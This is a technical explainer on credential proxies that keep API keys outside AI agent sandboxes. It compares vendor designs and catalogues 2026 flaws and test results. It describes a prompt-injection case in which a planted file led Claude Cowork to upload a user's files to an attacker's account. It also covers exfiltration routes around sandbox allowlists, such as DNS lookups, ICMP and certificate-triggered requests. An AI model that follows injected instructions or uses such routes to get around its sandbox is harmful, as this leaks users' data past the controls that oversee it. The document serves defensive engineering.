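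## Proxies that attach the credential outside the sandbox

Moving the harness out of the sandbox doesn't help with commands that need a credential of their own, such as `git push` or a script that lists a project's open issues through GitHub's API. A credential proxy is a program that runs outside the sandbox and adds the real credential to outgoing requests, so commands can use a service without having access to the credential. ZenML's *Credential proxy*, a guide for people who build agents, puts the token in a separate container because the worker that runs the model's commands is "the last place a credential should live".

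### Claude Code's git proxy, October 2025

In October 2025 Anthropic released a web version of Claude Code that runs each session in a cloud sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the sandbox contains neither the user's git credentials nor their signing keys. Git connects to a proxy and logs in with a custom scoped credential. The proxy verifies that credential and then checks the requested operation, including which repository and branch it would change. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

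The branch check adds a limit that GitHub's tokens lack. An owner can restrict a token to one repository but not to one branch, so a command that holds the token can push to any branch that the project's rules don't protect. Git lists the branches to be updated at the start of a push, so a proxy that understands git's format can reject pushes to any branch but the permitted one. The proxy therefore prevents some misuse of the token as well as its theft, although an agent following injected instructions could still push bad code to the permitted branch.

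Commands in the sandbox can presumably read the scoped credential, since git has to send it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the proxy would accept that credential from another machine. Pluto found that a similar proxy in Managed Agents rejected a sandbox's token when it was sent from a different container.

### One request to GitHub's API

A proxy built for git can't help a script that uses GitHub's web API. More general proxies work on HTTP, the protocol that most web services share. If an agent runs a script that asks GitHub for a project's open issues, a typical proxy handles the request like this:

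1. The script starts with `GITHUB_TOKEN` set to a placeholder, a worthless value that the sandbox holds in place of the real token.
2. The script puts the placeholder in an Authorization header and tries to open an encrypted connection to `api.github.com`. The sandbox directs the connection to the proxy.
3. The proxy presents a certificate for `api.github.com` that it has signed itself. The script accepts the certificate because the sandbox's list of trusted authorities includes the proxy's. The encrypted connection therefore ends at the proxy, which can read the request.
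4. The proxy compares the destination with its rules. Some proxies check only the host, while others also check the port, path or method (whether the request reads data or changes it).
5. If the rules allow the request, the proxy fetches the real token and puts it in the header.
6. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection, checks GitHub's own certificate and forwards the request.
7. GitHub's response comes back to the proxy, which passes it to the script.

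The script sends this:

```
GET /repos/example/project/issues
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer placeholder-5c1e
```

GitHub receives this:

```
GET /repos/example/project/issues
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer <the real GitHub token>
```

Engineers call step 3 TLS termination, after Transport Layer Security, the protocol that encrypts web connections. It determines who can read what:

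| Party | Placeholder | Real token | Rest of the request and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script in the sandbox | Yes | Only if a response repeats it | Yes |
| Proxy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone watching the network between the proxy and GitHub | No | No | No |
| GitHub | No | Yes | Yes |

A thief who copies the placeholder to another computer can't log in to GitHub with it. But any command in the sandbox that sends the placeholder through the proxy can use the token, within whatever limits the proxy enforces. The proxy handles every credential and can read all the traffic it decrypts, so a flaw in it could be serious. Researchers found several such flaws in 2026.

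### How the 2026 designs differ

By late 2026, developers could choose from several general proxies. Docker and NVIDIA each offered one with their agent sandboxes, and LangChain offered one with its hosted LangSmith sandboxes. Anthropic had added one to Claude Code's sandbox, and the open-source sandbox nono also had one.

| Design | What the command holds | Which requests get the real credential |
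|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | The text `proxy-managed`, or a random placeholder | HTTPS requests to the domains listed for that credential |
| Claude Code's mask mode | A placeholder that changes every session | Requests to the hosts listed for that credential, or to every allowed host if there is no list |
| nono | A token that works only at the proxy, for one session | Requests that the policy for a particular tool allows |
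| LangSmith Auth Proxy | Nothing | Requests whose host and path match a rule |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | A placeholder | Requests that pass both a network check and a credential check |
| OpenShell's model route | Any text | Model requests to a special local address |

For services that Docker already supports, such as GitHub, the proxy overwrites the authentication header, whatever the command put there. The placeholder is needed only because some programs won't start without a key. Docker's *Manage credentials* also describes custom secrets for other services. For these, the proxy looks for the placeholder in headers the user has chosen and replaces it with the secret.

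In an earlier edition of Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy replaced a custom placeholder anywhere in the request. Docker later limited this to headers without explaining why. The limit makes sense because services often store or display the body of a request, such as the text of a comment, so a key inserted there could end up where a command can read it.

Docker's proxy also searches responses for any custom secret it has just inserted and masks any copies it finds, including base64 and percent-encoded ones. It blocks partial responses, which might contain only part of a key. Docker acknowledges that a service could still return the secret in a form the proxy doesn't recognise, for instance by splitting it across fields. Redacting command output has the same weakness.

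Docker can fetch a key by running a program on the developer's computer, such as GitHub's command-line tool. Docker tells users to keep these programs, and any files they load, out of folders the sandbox can write to, so that a sandboxed command can't change what runs outside the sandbox.

Claude Code's mask mode relies more on the user to limit where a credential can go. Its egress allowlist sets which network destinations sandboxed commands may contact, and each masked credential can have a shorter list of its own. In Anthropic's example, the proxy sends the GitHub token only to `api.github.com`, but the token for npm, the JavaScript package registry, has no list of its own, so a command can have the proxy send it to any host on the egress allowlist. If an attacker can read what arrives at one of those hosts, masking won't prevent theft. fnox, another tool with a credential proxy, warns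 of a similar risk with wildcards, because every host that matches the pattern can receive the real value.

Claude Code ignores mask entries in a project's own settings files, which prevents a malicious repository from naming its author's server as an approved destination. Mask mode needs an experimental setting that turns on TLS termination. Without it, the placeholder reaches the service unchanged and the login fails, but the real credential stays safe.

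Most of these designs let every command in the sandbox use a credential once the user has supplied it. *nono*, nolabs-ai's introduction to its project of the same name, describes giving a credential to a single tool instead. When an agent runs `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, nono starts it in a separate sandbox with its own policy. In the example, `gh` can only list and view issues, and the proxy separately restricts the token to reading one repository's issues. A test script that contacted GitHub directly should get no token, and if it ran `gh`, it could use the token only to read that repository's issues.

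nono can also avoid the need for a specially trusted certificate. nono's *reverse.rs*, part of its source code, has the command send its request to a port on its own machine, and the proxy then makes the encrypted connection to the service. This works only with programs that let the user change a service's address, which most libraries for model providers do.

LangSmith's proxy adds a header to any request that matches a rule, so the sandbox doesn't need a placeholder. Loganathan (2026) explains in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* that LangChain controls the sandbox's network and can route all traffic through the proxy. Other systems set environment variables that direct programs to a proxy, but some programs ignore them. In Claude Code's sandbox, those programs can't connect.

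The LangSmith proxy can also obtain short-lived tokens as it needs them. It sends the destination's host and port to a service that the customer runs, which returns the headers to add. The proxy reuses these headers for a set time. If the customer's service fails or returns malformed data, the proxy rejects the sandbox's request. The long-lived credential used to obtain new tokens can stay in the customer's service, so it doesn't have to be stored in the sandbox or in a static proxy rule.

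OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox, separates permission to contact a host from permission to use a credential there. According to NVIDIA's *Providers*, the network policy must allow the program making the request to contact the destination, and the credential's own settings must cover the host, port and path. OpenShell therefore rejects a request that sends the GitHub placeholder to `uploads.example.com`, even if the sandbox may contact that host. NVIDIA's *Providers v2* describes an earlier version in which the destinations listed in a credential's profile didn't limit which requests could receive the credential.

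Calls to the model can take a separate route. NVIDIA's *Inference Routing* describes a local address, `inference.local`, where OpenShell discards any key the command sends and supplies the configured one. It also replaces the requested model with the one the owner chose, removes most other headers, and refuses any request whose type isn't on a short list. A command can therefore use the key to generate text but not, for example, to manage files stored with the provider. This route is less flexible because every sandbox on the same OpenShell gateway has to share one provider and one model.

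### When a real credential still gets in

Some of these products have settings or exceptions that let commands reach a real credential. Docker's main exception concerns OAuth, a standard in which a user signs in to a service and the program receives a token. Docker's proxy normally keeps the token on the host, but if the package that configures an agent's sandbox sets `passthrough: true`, the real token goes into the sandbox. Docker also warned that the proxy in its earlier edition didn't manage OAuth for third-party agents, so signing in from inside one of their sandboxes stored the real token there.

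Claude Code can mask part of a file, using a pattern that identifies the secret. If the pattern finds nothing, Claude Code skips the entry by default, and commands on Linux can then read the real file. Anthropic chose this default for credentials that may legitimately be absent. But the pattern could also stop matching because a tool changed the format of its login file, so the stricter setting, which blocks the file, is safer for a credential that is usually there. On a Mac, Claude Code normally blocks masked files, so tools that log in with them don't work in the sandbox.

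Masking doesn't apply to commands that run outside Claude Code's sandbox, and some tools may need to run there. On a Mac, `gh` and Google Cloud's command-line tools can fail to verify certificates inside the sandbox, and one of Anthropic's suggested fixes is to run them outside it. If a developer masks a GitHub token but runs `gh` outside the sandbox, `gh`, the tool most likely to use the token, gets the real one.

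### Requests that need more than a new header

Some services take the key in the web address instead of a header. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Providers* gives two examples. Telegram requests carry a bot's token in the path, as in `/bot<token>/sendMessage`, and YouTube searches carry the key after `key=` at the end of the address. OpenShell and nono can replace placeholders in both places. A proxy that changes only headers would forward the placeholder, and the service would reject the request.

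In HTTP's basic authentication, the program joins a user name and password and encodes them in base64 before sending them in a header. A search for the placeholder would miss it once it is encoded, so OpenShell decodes the header, replaces the placeholder and encodes the result again.

Requests to Amazon's cloud are harder because they don't contain the secret key. The program uses the key to calculate a signature:

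*signature* = HMAC(*k*, *summary of the request*)

Requests to Amazon's cloud are signed with HMAC, a function that combines a key and a text into a short code that nobody can feasibly calculate without the key. The signing key is derived from the secret key, the date, the cloud region and the service. The text includes a summary of the request's method, address, chosen headers and usually its body. Amazon repeats the calculation and rejects the request if the results differ. A signature made with a placeholder is therefore wrong, and the proxy can't fix it by replacing the placeholder, because the request doesn't contain the secret used to sign it.

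A proxy therefore has to discard the signature and calculate a new one with the real key. Claude Code recognises these requests by the placeholder for the access key's ID, which accompanies the signature. If the user masks the secret key but not the ID, the proxy can't recognise the request, and Amazon rejects it. Claude Code also can't re-sign streaming uploads or presigned URLs, which contain a signature so that someone else can use them, for example to download a file.

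NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* lists a 10 MiB limit on request bodies when the signature covers the body, because OpenShell's proxy must read the whole body before it can sign. For larger uploads, OpenShell can sign only the headers and pass the body through as it arrives. The signature then doesn't protect the body from changes, although the encrypted connection to Amazon still does. OpenShell can't reproduce the signatures in uploads where the program signs each chunk separately.

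Most databases use their own protocols, and OpenShell can replace credentials only in HTTP traffic. Even a proxy that could read the database traffic might not find a password to replace. In PostgreSQL's default login method, for example, the client uses the password to calculate an answer to a random challenge. To supply the credential, a proxy would have to understand the protocol and complete the login itself.

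Claude Code can mask the password inside a `DATABASE_URL` and leave the rest readable, so programs can still parse it. But most database drivers ignore proxy settings and can't connect from inside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests running the script that needs the database outside the sandbox and asking the user to approve each run. The user has to review the script every time, because Claude may be able to edit it. It may be simpler to use a test database with a low-value password and a sandbox that allows the connection.

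Some services require a client certificate, which the client proves it owns by signing part of the exchange that opens the encrypted connection. The proxy makes a separate connection to the service, so it can't reuse the command's signature and has to hold the certificate's private key to sign for itself. The key can then stay out of the sandbox, but only if the proxy supports client certificates.

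A program that pins certificates accepts only a certificate or key that its developer specified, so it rejects the proxy's certificate even if the sandbox trusts it. The user can exempt the service from TLS termination, but then the proxy can't read the request or add a credential to it. Otherwise, someone has to change the program to accept the proxy's certificate.

SSH logins also rely on signatures, so a proxy has no token to insert. Docker forwards the user's ssh-agent connection into the sandbox by default, although newer configuration packages have to request it. Claude Code's sandbox may block the ssh-agent socket on Linux. If it does, git has to read the key from a file, which other sandboxed commands can also read. Developers can avoid this by having git use HTTPS with a masked token.

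### Corvic's experiments, September 2026

The search for keys in Corvic AI's sandbox was part of two experiments Kenney and colleagues ran on 27 September 2026 to test the company's Corvic Security Vault. The vault stores each service's credential and address in a record called a connector, and code in the sandbox receives only the connector's identifier. One experiment used a connector for GitHub, and the other used one for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

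The researchers scored 16 probes in seven areas and wrote down the expected result of each beforehand. Five probes tested whether the vault tied credentials to the right host, and one tested whether an authorised connector worked. The other ten, two for each remaining area, covered environment variables, files, cloud metadata services, unrelated destinations, and whether the code could observe the credential. All 16 gave the expected result.

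The positive control was a request to GitHub for the account's details. It succeeded even though the code held no token and added no Authorization header, so the vault must have supplied the credential. Without this control, a sandbox with no network connection could have passed many of the tests.

For the negative controls, the researchers contacted three echo services, which send back the request they receive. None returned a credential. They also called OpenAI's API, which replied that authentication was missing, even when the GitHub connector was attached. These results rule out a vault that adds its credential to every request.

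The searches inside the sandbox found 20 environment variables, none with a suspicious name or a value in a recognised credential format. The process environment file was readable but contained no match, and none of the 12 usual credential files existed. Requests to Amazon's and Google's metadata services timed out after six seconds. The researchers note that a timeout shows only that the code couldn't reach those services during the test.

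The call to FRED failed because FRED requires its key in the web address, but the connector was set up to put it in an Authorization header. FRED returned a missing-key error. No credential leaked, and the researchers report the failure as evidence that storing a key safely doesn't ensure that the proxy sends it correctly.

The 16 security results exclude the FRED failure, which is reasonable because it was a configuration error. But the probe for a working connector appears to be the successful GitHub call, so the total counts only the connector that worked. A better summary would be that all 16 scored probes passed and one of the two connectors couldn't log in.

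The failure also weakens the FRED experiment's other results. If the vault attached no usable key to any request, the echo services would have had nothing to reveal. The GitHub experiment is better evidence because it showed that the vault was adding a credential to the right requests. A search for common credential formats could also miss FRED's keys, which are plain strings of 32 letters and digits, whereas GitHub's tokens begin with recognisable prefixes.

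Kenney and colleagues tested a product their employer sells, in their own account, and call the study small. They did not repeat the probes to measure variation or test the system under many simultaneous requests. They also did not test several ways an attacker might get around the check on destinations, including redirects, in which an approved server tells the client to send its request elsewhere, and DNS rebinding, in which a host name leads to one address when the proxy checks it and another when the proxy connects. Other untested cases were a compromised destination, the capture of OAuth tokens during renewal, browser-based tools, and sessions with MCP tool servers. Nor did they verify how the vault encrypts stored tokens or separates different customers' credentials.

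## Flaws found in credential proxies during 2026

Kenney and colleagues left several ways around a proxy's checks untested, but other researchers and the vendors found flaws in 2026. Some let the real credential escape. Others didn't expose the credential but let a command send out files or other data by a route the sandbox allowed. Developers need to know which loss a flaw could cause, because replacing a stolen key doesn't bring back copied files.

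### A kit that could redirect the developer's key

Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in a small virtual machine, and Docker promises that real keys never enter it. Developers can set up an agent with a kit, a packaged configuration that Docker fetches from a registry, a git repository or a local folder. A kit lists the services it needs and the domains that should receive each key. From version 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, Docker asked developers to approve a kit's request for a credential and saved the approved service and domains.

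Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that the proxy checked only whether the developer had approved the service, then sent the key to whatever domains the current version of the kit listed, ignoring the saved domains. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026) describes Kennedy's test of the flaw, CVE-2026-136998. Kennedy approved a kit that sent its key only to `api.anthropic.com`, then replaced the kit with a version that named a test server. Docker created the next sandbox without a prompt, and the proxy sent the dummy key to the test server.

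Docker's promise was literally true because the key never entered the sandbox. Kennedy explains in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* that an attacker needed one legitimate approval and then an update to the kit. The sandbox's egress allowlist wouldn't have stopped the theft, because a new version of the kit could add its own server to the list without an approval prompt. Docker's log recorded that the connection was allowed, but not that the proxy had added a key.

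Thirteen built-in services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Google, share this code, though Kennedy tested only Anthropic's. Docker makes stored keys available to every sandbox on the machine by default, so a kit that a developer tried on a small test project could have taken the key they use for all their projects. Nobody has reported an attack.

Kennedy rated the flaw 6.9 out of 10 on the current version of CVSS, the standard severity scale. Docker rated it 5.6, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026). The scores differ because Kennedy counted harm to the account that the stolen key opens, and Docker did not. Counting that harm makes more sense for a credential flaw, because a thief wants the key in order to use the account.

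Docker fixed the flaw on 30 November in version 0.55.0. IT之家's *请升级：Docker沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响OpenAI、GitHub等AI服务* (2026) reports that the proxy now enforces the approved destinations, with separate lists for API keys and OAuth tokens, and treats an approval without a destination as missing. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to upgrade, review past approvals and replace their keys if they detect suspicious activity. Such activity may be hard to detect when the log doesn't show where the proxy sent a key, so anyone who ran a third-party kit that changed during those eleven weeks should probably replace the keys anyway.

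Docker had already tightened related checks. According to its release notes, version 0.51.0, from 3 November, stopped inserting custom secrets that had no destination host. Version 0.54.0 checked kit permissions more strictly and came with a warning that users might have to confirm them again. Neither change closed the flaw, which affected every version from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0.

### Two credentials on one request

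Docker published two more flaws in its proxy on 8 October, both listed in stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*. CVE-2026-105452 did not expose the real key, though it sounds like a credential leak.

Some services accept a credential in any of several headers. Docker's proxy added the real key in one header and removed credentials from the others only if it recognised them as placeholders. A command could therefore put an attacker's credential in another header, and the service would receive both that credential and the real key. If the service used the attacker's credential, the request ran under the attacker's account, and the attacker could obtain any data in the request. The real key still went only to the service it belonged to. To prevent this, a proxy has to remove every credential the command supplied, whatever its value, before adding its own.

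CVE-2026-105570, published the same day, could expose real credentials. When a user signs in through OAuth, Docker's proxy normally masks the tokens before they reach the sandbox. The masking code treated host names as case-sensitive, but the routing code ignored case. A command could use this difference to reach the real service without triggering the masking. If the user then completed the sign-in, the real tokens entered the sandbox.

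Real keys also entered Docker's sandboxes without going through the proxy. In July, Docker let developers connect to a sandbox over SSH, and the connection copied variables such as `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` and `GH_TOKEN` from the developer's computer. Docker turned this off by default five days later. In August, it also stopped Claude's desktop app from exposing the app's login tokens inside the sandbox when connecting over SSH.

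Daytona (2026), another sandbox provider, found a leak in requests going into its sandboxes. Its proxy passed on the Authorization header from these requests, so code in a sandbox could steal the credential of the account that had launched the sandbox. The thief could then use the organisation's other sandboxes, and this would appear as ordinary activity in Daytona's audit logs. Daytona changed the proxy to remove the header less than five hours after receiving the report. Checking only outgoing traffic would have missed this leak and both SSH leaks.

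### Files uploaded to an approved address

Anthropic reports a case in which a Claude Cowork user lost files, but no credentials, to an attacker. Cowork's virtual machine could contact only the hosts on its egress allowlist, which included `api.anthropic.com` because Cowork needs it to reach Claude. A malicious file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to Anthropic's file storage. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its allowlist, and the files went into the attacker's account.

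Anthropic now suggests thinking of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant". It had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but a command that can contact a host can use every function the host offers. For example, a developer might allow GitHub so that an agent can download libraries, but GitHub also accepts comments and uploads. The Comment and Control attack in April used GitHub comments to carry stolen keys.

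Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a proxy that intercepts traffic to its API and accepts only requests with the virtual machine's own session token, so it rejects an attacker's key, even a valid one. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address.

The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine, closer to the code it is supposed to restrict, because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request made by Cowork from one made by any other customer's program. According to Anthropic, only two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if a command gained root access inside it. The proxy presumably would not, because it runs inside the same machine.

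### Routes the allowlist didn't cover

Docker's allowlist applied to web traffic but not to DNS lookups, which programs use to find a host's address from its name. A lookup normally reaches a server that the domain's owner controls, so a command could send data to a domain the allowlist would have blocked by including the data in the name it looked up.

OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) lists versions from 0.13.0 as affected and 0.33.0 as fixed. A DNS name can have at most 253 characters, so sending data out in DNS names is too slow for a large project but works for a database password from a `.env` file.

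Docker's DNS filtering was later too strict and blocked lookups for some hosts that the policy allowed only on an unusual port. Version 0.39.0 fixed this.

According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026), Docker also failed to block outgoing ICMP, the protocol behind the `ping` command, when it rebuilt a sandbox's network after a restart. It did block ICMP when it first created the network, so testing a new sandbox would not have revealed the flaw.

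Amazon's sandbox for agent-written code had a similar gap. The Hacker News reported in March 2026 that the sandbox allowed DNS queries even when the customer had chosen "no network access". Kinnaird McQuade of the security company BeyondTrust warned that attackers could use these queries to control code in the sandbox and take data out.

Vercel, a cloud company that runs customers' code in sandboxes, applies the same domain policy to DNS and web traffic, and its firewall adds credentials outside the sandbox (Vercel, *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*). In October the security startup AIR found a way around the policy. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that a specially made digital certificate sent to an approved server could trigger a request to an attacker's server. That request could carry data out, even though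 the sandbox had contacted only the approved server.

Vercel told AIR that it needed time to find a patch. Niv Hoffman, AIR's chief technology officer, said Vercel didn't yet know how to make one. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, but couldn't rule it out.

One security executive told Smalley that an approved server could become an "unwitting courier for stolen credentials". This is a risk for any key a developer has copied into the sandbox, but the credentials Vercel's firewall adds aren't in the sandbox to be stolen. The flaw is hard to fix because a firewall around the sandbox can't control what another company's server does after it receives a permitted request. Anthropic could block the headers that made its servers fetch other addresses because it knows how its own API works, but Vercel has to consider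 any server its customers approve.

### What a proxy has to check

These cases suggest five conditions for a sound proxy:

| Condition | How a proxy could meet it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bind each credential to a destination | Compare every request with the approved hosts, ignoring capital letters | A command misuses the credential at an approved host |
| Take rules only from a trusted source | Ignore destinations named by a kit or project until the developer accepts them | The developer accepts a bad rule |
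| Ask again when the rules change | Save the approved rules and compare them before each run | The developer approves without reading |
| Check whose account a request uses | Reject or remove any credential the proxy doesn't recognise | The host accepts uploads without a login |
| Cover every way out | Apply one policy to web traffic, DNS and other protocols, and reapply it after a restart | An approved server passes the data on |

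If Docker asked about every kit update, developers would probably pay less attention to each prompt, as Claude Code's users did. Asking only when an update changes the services or destinations would keep the prompts rare enough to be worth reading.

Docker introduced signatures on kits in August. A signature can show that an update came from the same publisher as the original, but this doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker. Developers can also pin a kit to one exact version. This prevents a silent change of destination, but they miss security fixes until they choose a newer version.

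A proxy can check the account most easily when it already holds the right credential for a host, because it can treat every other credential as foreign. Anthropic repaired Cowork this way. A proxy that only replaces placeholders needs an extra rule, because a request with an attacker's working key contains no placeholder. If a host accepts anonymous uploads, there is no account to check, so the owner has to block uploads to it or leave it off the list.

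A proxy should also log each time it adds a credential, with the destination and the rule that allowed it. These logs would not have prevented the theft Kennedy demonstrated, but they would have let developers check whether it had happened to them.

### Standard tools and home-made ones

Anthropic concludes from Cowork that the software a company builds itself is often its weakest protection. It says its own allowlist proxy failed, while its standard isolation tools have been dependable: the hypervisor, which runs virtual machines; gVisor; and seccomp, a Linux feature that limits what a process can request from the kernel. Anthropic says this is because capable attackers had been testing gVisor and seccomp long before companies started building AI agents.

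Docker's record seems to support this. Stack.watch lists 12 flaws for 2026, not yet including the kit flaw, and nearly all are in software around the virtual machine, such as the proxy, the DNS server and the tools for sharing files. None is described as a fault in the hypervisor's isolation. The Hacker News reported in September that Docker had fixed two flaws that let code in the sandbox reach files or sockets elsewhere on the developer's computer. The file flaw, which affected Macs, had a severity score of 9.4. Flaws like these can expose the real keys even if the proxy is perfect, because the keys are stored on that computer.

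A list of Docker's flaws leaves out most Linux flaws, which have their own entries. A count of known flaws also depends on how hard people have looked for them. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compare five sandbox products on six measures, including their history of flaws, how much of the host they expose to attack and how quickly they receive fixes. They argue that no single measure is enough to judge a product.

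Standard software also failed in 2026. In August, Vercel (2026) offered up to $1 million in total to people who could break its sandbox. Yibelo's *PwnEscape* reports that the only finding rated critical was in the Linux kernel, not Vercel's own code, and that it led to an escape from a virtual machine to its host. Vercel's chief executive publicly confirmed the discovery in October, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). The escape from Cowork's virtual machine that Accomplish AI reported in July also used a kernel flaw. Anthropic's sandboxes rely on a kernel, but its list of dependable tools doesn't include one.

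The Cowork case is weaker support for Anthropic's conclusion than it first appears. The mistake was deciding that checking the destination was enough. Anthropic's proxy correctly applied its rule, which was to allow traffic to `api.anthropic.com`, and a well-tested proxy from another company would also have allowed the upload under that rule.

Docker's kit flaw fits Anthropic's conclusion better, because Docker wrote new code to save the approved domains but never made the proxy use them. The header and capital-letter flaws were also mistakes in code that handles credentials. These cases are a good reason to review new proxy code especially carefully, but not to trust standard isolation on its own.

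These flaws also don't show that a company would be safer writing its own proxy than using Docker's. Kennedy could examine Docker's proxy because anyone can install it, and Docker could then send the fix to every user. A private proxy might contain the same mistake for years without an outside researcher testing it.

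## What an agent can still do without holding a key

Even a proxy with none of these flaws lets the agent use the credentials it protects. Suppose a developer gives an agent a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with a GitHub token that can write to one repository. No command in the sandbox can copy the token. But if the agent misreads its task or follows an injected instruction and tries to delete the `release-2` branch, the proxy attaches the token as usual. GitHub checks that the token may change the repository, then deletes the branch.

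The agent never holds the token, but it still has the token's authority, because the proxy adds the token to the agent's requests and GitHub carries them out. The proxy is like Hardy's confused deputy, since it can check a request but not whether the developer wanted it. If the agent deleted a branch by mistake, a colleague with a recent copy could restore it in minutes. If the credential were for a database service, a mistaken deletion could destroy a company's only copy of its records.

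### What hiding the key prevents

An attacker without a copy of the token can't use it from their own computer. They have to work through the agent's sandbox, and they lose access when the session ends. Until then, a command in the sandbox could relay their requests if the egress allowlist lets it contact the attacker.

The owner can also cut off access in one place. Lens' *Credential Bindings*, the documentation for a commercial credential proxy, explains that the proxy stops adding the credential as soon as the owner changes the policy. Cutting off access doesn't undo anything an agent has already done.

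The proxy can also limit the rate, destination and size of requests, as in the design that Maiti planned for the healthcare company's nine agents. Limits on rate and size make it harder to copy a large database, but they don't stop a deletion that takes one small request.

Much of this protection disappears if the hidden credential can be used to create new ones. With a cloud administrator's credential, a command can usually issue access keys, and the cloud service returns each new key in its response. A proxy that masks only the credentials it already holds would pass the new key to the command, which could send it elsewhere. Owners should therefore not give an agent permission to create credentials.

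### Corvic's threat ratings

Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats with and without a vault like Corvic's. They scored likelihood and impact on a scale from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection (through material the agent reads) | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
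| Discovery of credentials in the runtime | 20 | 4 |
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

These scores are expert judgements, not measurements, and Kenney and colleagues use them only to set priorities. The scale is ordinal, so a fall from 20 to 4 doesn't mean that the vault removes 80% of the risk. They probed the sandbox, and the results support the low score for discovering credentials, but they didn't test how often an injected instruction could misuse a connector.

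The over-privileged connector has the highest remaining score with the vault, at 15, down from 20. If the ratings are whole numbers, 20 must be 4 × 5 and 15 must be 3 × 5, so the vault probably lowered one rating by one point. Such a small reduction is reasonable because a vault doesn't change what a service lets a token do.

The drop in the prompt injection score is harder to explain. The score falls from 25 (5 × 5) to 12, which can only be 3 × 4, so the likelihood and impact ratings must both have fallen. A vault plausibly reduces the impact because the attacker can't take the key, but it doesn't change the text the model reads or make the model less likely to obey it. The lower likelihood rating makes sense only if it refers to the chance of harm rather than the chance that an injection succeeds.

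Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable extension of their study would be to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against an agent with a vault. Such a test could count unwanted deletions and messages as well as stolen keys.

### Narrow scopes, and Anthropic's objection

If an agent only needs to read, the proxy can hold a read-only token. GitHub will then refuse to delete a branch even if the agent requests it and the proxy forwards the request. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing, so that an agent reviewing code never uses a token that can change it.

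An agent that pushes code to GitHub needs write access to the repository's contents, which also lets it delete branches. The owner can't remove only the right to delete from the token, but can protect the `release-2` branch with a repository rule. A token can be scoped only as narrowly as the service's permissions allow, and those permissions often don't match the job.

Anthropic objects to narrow scoping because it "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", and Claude keeps getting smarter. It raises this objection in its account of the shared container, where a stolen token could start new sessions. An engineer who left a weak token there would be assuming that no model could find a harmful use for it.

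A capable model might combine permissions to reach much more than a token's narrow scope suggests. For example, a token that only allows reading a repository also lets the agent read any password saved in it. A token that allows writing code might let the agent change an automated job that runs with powerful cloud keys.

This is a good argument against relying on a weak token left in the sandbox. Narrow scopes are still useful with a proxy, because the proxy attaches the token to every request its rules allow, and the scope limits what those requests can do. GitHub won't delete a branch for a request that carries a read-only token, however capable the model is. Similarly, Anthropic writes elsewhere that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can write to the production system.

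An engineer should therefore judge a scope by everything it lets an agent do, directly or indirectly. Before giving an agent write access to a repository, they should check which automated jobs run the repository's code and what credentials those jobs use.

### Short lifetimes

Short lifetimes limit the damage from a leaked token, because a thief can use it only until it expires. Lens's proxy uses tokens that last 60 seconds when an agent manages Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines.

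Short-lived tokens protect less against misuse than against theft, because the proxy requests a new token before the old one expires. The agent keeps its access for as long as the proxy renews the tokens, which could be all day. To limit that, the owner has to put a time limit on the permission itself, for instance by allowing write access for an hour and then returning the agent to read-only.

Short lifetimes also help with tokens that people forget about. A developer may create a token for one job, save it in a file and leave it there for months. If the token expires the same day, an agent that finds it after that can't use it.

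### Rules on the request

A proxy can apply finer limits than the service does by checking each request's method and path before adding the token. HTTP requests that only read data normally use the GET method, while GitHub's ordinary web API uses DELETE to remove a branch, so a rule that allows only GET would block that deletion.

But an agent that needs to push code must be able to send other requests, and there are several ways to delete a branch:

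| Route | Request | Where the deletion appears |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's ordinary web API | DELETE, to an address that names the branch | Method and path |
| `git push` | POST, to the repository's git address | Body, in git's own format |
| GitHub's GraphQL API | POST, to one address for all operations | Body, as text in the GraphQL query language |

A rule that blocks DELETE requests closes only the first route. A push that deletes a branch has the same method and path as a push that updates one, so the proxy has to read the request body to tell them apart. Anthropic's git proxy can check the branch because it parses git's format. A general proxy can either block GraphQL completely or inspect each query.

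Kenney and colleagues want the proxy or another fixed program to check more than a request's method and path. The checks would include the request's structure, the customer account it affects, the volume of data and whether the user is entitled to it. The program would run outside the model so that an injected instruction can't override its checks.

These checks need more upkeep than a scope does. The owner has to know what dangerous operations look like in each service's requests, and update the rules when the service adds new ones. An allowlist of known requests is safer than a list of forbidden ones, for the same reason as with environment variables, but an agent will sometimes need to make a legitimate request that nobody listed.

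### Approval before the proxy attaches a credential

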